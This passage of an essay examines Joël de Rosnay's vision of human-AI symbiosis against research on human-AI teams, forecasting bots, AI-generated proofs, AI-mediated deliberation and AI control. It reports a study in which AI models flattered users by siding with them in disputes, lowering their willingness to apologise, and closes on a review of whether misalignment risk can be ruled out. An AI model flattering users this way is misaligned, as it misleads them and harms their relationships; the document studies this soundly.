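De Rosnay acknowledged in 2015 that many people think integration into something larger would trivialise humankind. He replied that it would do the opposite, because altruism and solidarity might develop in ways nobody can yet imagine. This repeats his earlier hope without giving a new reason for it. The jacket of *The Symbiotic Man*, by de Rosnay (2000), gives a better answer, which is that human beings are more than cells because they have free will, and can decide whether the cybiont, his planetary organism, becomes a nurturing partner or a Frankenstein's monster. But if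 free will makes people different from cells, the fact that cells flourish in a body is weak evidence that people would flourish in a network.

Principia Cybernetica, a web project on systems and evolution that Heylighen helped to run, requires that free will be "preserved as an inviolable foundation" if people ever merge into a "super-being". De Rosnay's scheme would be safer with a rule like this. Mebe Zoa thinks technology could lead humanity to a better future if people integrate it well, but he warns that a biology limited to the mechanics and chemistry of living things could make what is specifically human disappear.

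### Control, disconnection and boycotts

De Rosnay begins his 2015 column by predicting that AI will open new dimensions of the brain as long as human beings can "ensure worldwide control" of it. This concedes a lot to Hawking and Gates, who feared that people would fail to control AI. De Rosnay did not say who would exercise this control, and in late 2026 nobody exercises it. He advised educating both people and robots, since he thought people should fear AI "less than natural stupidity".

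De Rosnay was more worried in 2011, when he said the planetary organism might turn into a Big Brother or a "FrankenWorld", a parasite that would destroy humanity. He said people did not control how fast technology was developing and did not seem able to regulate complex systems democratically. Digital tools might help them do so, but that was "still only a wish". He called for large international debates that would include charities and developing countries as well as politicians and industry.

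His interviewer that year pointed out that the partners in a strict symbiosis cannot survive apart, and asked whether people would not need to disconnect. De Rosnay answered with the idea of an "optional symbiosis" and added that brains need pauses, a kind of reset, to absorb what they learn. He spoke of creating the conditions for unplugging but did not propose a legal right to it. France later introduced a modest one, which since 2017 has required larger companies to negotiate with their staff about disconnecting from work messages outside working hours.

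De Rosnay probably can't consistently compare people to cells in a body and say they are free to leave the symbiosis. A cell that leaves the body usually dies, and if a cell is more itself inside the body, then by the same analogy a person who leaves the symbiosis becomes less himself.

By 2017 he was most concerned about the large platforms. He told The Agility Effect that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon had become "business-States", which turn their users into "pronetarians" who create value for them without being paid. He told Logean that these companies were also building monopolies on people's health data. He thought states were "powerless to deal with these companies" and relied instead on co-regulation, in which citizens use the network to act together against a monopoly, for example through a "cyber boycott". He told Logean that such action had already worked against some companies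 and crooked politicians, but he named no cases.

States have proved stronger than de Rosnay expected. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google more than four billion euros over its Android phone software, and the EU's data protection law took effect. Boycotts have had less success. In July 2020 more than a thousand advertisers boycotted Facebook over hate speech, but the company's revenue that quarter was still about a fifth higher than a year earlier.

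Individual users have even less reason to join in. Users who leave a platform lose touch with their friends, and the free-rider problem that Resch raised applies to boycotts too. Boycotters would also have to organise largely on the platforms they were boycotting.

In 1998 de Rosnay had been more cautious about direct action by connected citizens. When Casalegno asked him whether instant electronic feedback from the public to its leaders could endanger democracy, he called it particularly dangerous, because people who answer at once follow passing fashions and societies need time to respond. Applying his systems thinking, he considered elected representatives and other intermediaries indispensable because they damp the swings of opinion until slower trends become visible.

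In 2013 de Rosnay and Novel wanted a compromise between regulation from above and co-creation from below. By 2017 de Rosnay had largely dropped the regulation from above, although he called a tax on robots, which only a state could collect, "an idea worth pursuing".

Hyperhumanism lacks institutions like the intermediaries of 1998. De Rosnay names no body to govern the network, and no way for a member to appeal against its decisions. He also does not say how anyone would know that hyperhumanism had failed. If people became more connected but no kinder, he could reply that the symbiosis was not yet close enough. To rule out that reply, he would have to choose a measure in advance, such as the time or money people give to strangers, and set a date by which it should rise.

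### Later statements

De Rosnay's views on generative AI are hard to find. His latest dated appearance on the subject of symbiosis seems to be in the programme of ISEA (2023), an international symposium on electronic art in Paris from 16 to 21 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The symposium's theme was symbiosis, and he was one of five presenters on a panel called "Towards the symbiotic human?".

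In 2017, de Rosnay told Logean that social networks, blogs and sharing platforms would make the organised collective possible. Six years later, his own panel mainly asked whether human relations through screens amount to a victory of transhumanism over humanism, instead of an evolution towards the symbiotic human he had imagined. The panel's summary, by Anger-de Friberg, de Rosnay and colleagues in *Forum Changer d'ère*, mentions AI only in passing, as an example of "future humanoid robots".

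## Does connecting people with AI make them more capable and more generous?

Hyperhumanism depends on the factual claims that people who work closely with AI become more capable and more generous. Researchers have studied both claims, though none designed a study to test de Rosnay's ideas. Most of their experiments give one person one AI and one task, whereas he is concerned with whole societies over decades. The results are still relevant to his argument because, in his account, symbiosis starts with individuals working alongside AI.

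### People and AI on the same task

Researchers say that AI has *augmented* a person who does better with it than without it. They speak of *synergy* only when the pair does better than either would alone. A novice who copies a chess program's moves is augmented, since he will beat most club players, but there is no synergy because he adds nothing to the program. De Rosnay needs only augmentation to say that AI makes people more capable, but he needs synergy to answer Hawking's fear that people cannot compete with AI.

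*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It converted the results to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies. This time AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

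| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 include AI alone |
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.53 puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. This substantial gain supports de Rosnay's claim that AI augments people. But in both analyses, human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better partner alone. The intervals overlap, so the shortfall has not clearly grown, but it persists with generative AI.

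In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. The pair did better than either partner alone when the person was stronger (an effect size of 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. Their accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews was 55% on their own and 69% with the AI, which is below the 73% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

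The likely explanation is that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision. With the hotel reviews, the person reduced the AI's performance. That is worse for de Rosnay than either case in the worked example on his Malthus argument, where human ability added to the AI's or multiplied it.

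In principle, a person who is less accurate than an AI can still improve on its estimates, provided that the two make different mistakes and the person's estimate does not get too much weight. Suppose both estimate the same quantity, their errors are unrelated and average out to zero, and the person's errors are typically twice as large. If the AI's average squared error is 1, the person's is 4. Taking the midpoint of the two estimates gives an average squared error of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than the AI alone. Giving the AI's estimate 80% of the weight reduces the error to 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, which is better than the AI alone. A person who makes the final decision can easily give his own opinion too much weight.

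People and AI may do better when they divide the work. In the 2026 analysis, synergy was greater when they handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is a correlation and that other features of those experiments might explain it. The finding fits de Rosnay's 1998 example of the secretary and her software agents.

Both analyses may understate de Rosnay's case because they leave out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, where the argument for combining them would be strongest. But many experiments in the 2026 analysis tested models much weaker than today's, because it includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to run and publish. If the pattern in the 2024 analysis holds, people will improve the result on fewer tasks as AI gets better, which would weaken his case.

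### Forecasters and bots

Forecasting contests compare whole teams, which is closer to what de Rosnay means by collective intelligence. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so this is effectively a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The organisation behind ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records, reached a similar conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

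The best human forecasters are still ahead of the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. When people and bots are about equally accurate, averaging their forecasts should help unless they make the same mistakes, so forecasting is one of the more promising places to look for the synergy that de Rosnay's argument depends on. This contest can't show how a mixed team would do, because people and bots competed separately.

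Wilson also reports a result that counts against simply connecting more minds. The ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, because most of the added bots were weaker forecasters. People might differ from bots in this respect, but a planetary network would also include many poor forecasters, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

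### Who had the ideas?

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables joining a group of towns. Their algorithm finds it in time proportional to the size of the network. The fastest earlier methods either relied on random choices or took very slightly longer.

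In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their account of how they did it. An OpenAI model, 6.2 Astra, generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers then verified, simplified and clarified the argument. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the same problem.

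This is a human–AI team, but it reverses the roles de Rosnay gave people and AI, since the AI was creative and the people checked and edited. Computers can now do some of the checking too. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson describes 372 mathematical results that OpenAI had released the day before. Some came with certificates in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, although almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems, told him the proof read as if its author were on psychedelics.

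In the spanning-tree case, people mostly added an explanation that other people could follow. That is valuable, but the AI did not need it to solve the problem, and AI may learn to write clearer proofs. Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI because a proof is either right or wrong. When a town decides where to build a road, people first have to settle what they want, and a more intelligent planner cannot settle it for them. De Rosnay's point that machines cannot fully grasp human values would be stronger if it were about authority, because even an AI that understood people's values perfectly would have no right to choose among them on people's behalf.

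### Was AI "still undeveloped"?

De Rosnay fairly described AI as "still undeveloped" in 2015, when no AI could hold a long conversation or write a substantial program. But he was wrong about how fast it was advancing, because the computing power used to train the largest systems was already growing faster than Moore's law.

In September 2025, Aaronson wrote that AI could "help you get unstuck if you otherwise know what you're doing" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, he described an AI that had supplied the main ideas for a major result. In some areas of mathematics, the period in which AI was mainly an expert's assistant seems to have lasted little more than a year. De Rosnay allowed decades for the move from complementarity to augmented collective intelligence. If other fields follow mathematics, people will have much less time to build the partnership he describes before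 AI can do most of the work without them.

### Does AI make people more generous?

The evidence on generosity is thinner, and most of it concerns opinions and intentions. The most encouraging study is Tessler and colleagues' *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), which involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In small groups, each person wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The group criticised the winning draft, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views often moved closer together.

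A preference of 56% is modest, since 50% would mean the AI and human mediators did equally well. Reaching agreement also doesn't show generosity, because nobody in the study had to give anything up. Still, the successful statements took account of dissenting members as well as the majority. This matters for de Rosnay because critics accuse the superorganism tradition of hiding conflict.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found an effect in the other direction. They first tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average.

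They then ran two experiments to find out what such flattery does to people:

- In the first, 804 people read about an invented quarrel and then saw either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the readers' verdict. They answered as if the quarrel were their own. Those who saw the flattering reply were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and rated themselves 62% more in the right.
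- In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of conversation. Willingness to repair it was 10% lower with the flattering version, about half a point on a seven-point scale, and people rated themselves 25% more in the right.

The second experiment is more relevant to ordinary life, and its effect was much smaller. Both experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised. They also compared a flattering AI with a less flattering one, so they do not show whether people would have behaved better after talking to a friend or to nobody. Participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings therefore has a reason to keep the flattery. Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering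 AI mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may be part of why people became less willing to make up.

Although their effects differ, the mediator and the flatterer both produce text that people are likely to approve of. The flatterer has to please only one user, and the absent party to the quarrel has no say, while the mediator has to take other people's views into account because it must please everyone in the group. This partly supports de Rosnay's preference for the collective over the individual. But the benefit depends on how the AI is set up and whose approval it needs, and most people use AI alone.

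An older experiment without AI tests whether connection itself makes people cooperate. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (2011), placed 785 people in online networks where each could repeatedly pay to benefit all their neighbours. Cooperation declined over time when the links were fixed but stayed high when players could change them often, because they dropped partners who gave nothing. This supports de Rosnay's "optional symbiosis" better than his comparison of people to cells, since people needed to be able to leave for cooperation to last.

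None of these studies tests the mechanism de Rosnay relies on most, which is that AI is supposed to free up time for people to spend on others. Researchers could test it by giving AI tools to a randomly chosen half of a workforce and recording how both halves spend their time, including any hours the tools save.

### Can people keep control?

All of this is subject to the condition de Rosnay set in 2015, that human beings "ensure worldwide control" of AI. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined how well Anthropic, a leading developer, can show that its models are safe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's researchers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human intentions was low in July 2026. But their main reason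 was that the models' abilities were still limited, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". That reassurance covers only one company and will weaken as its models improve.
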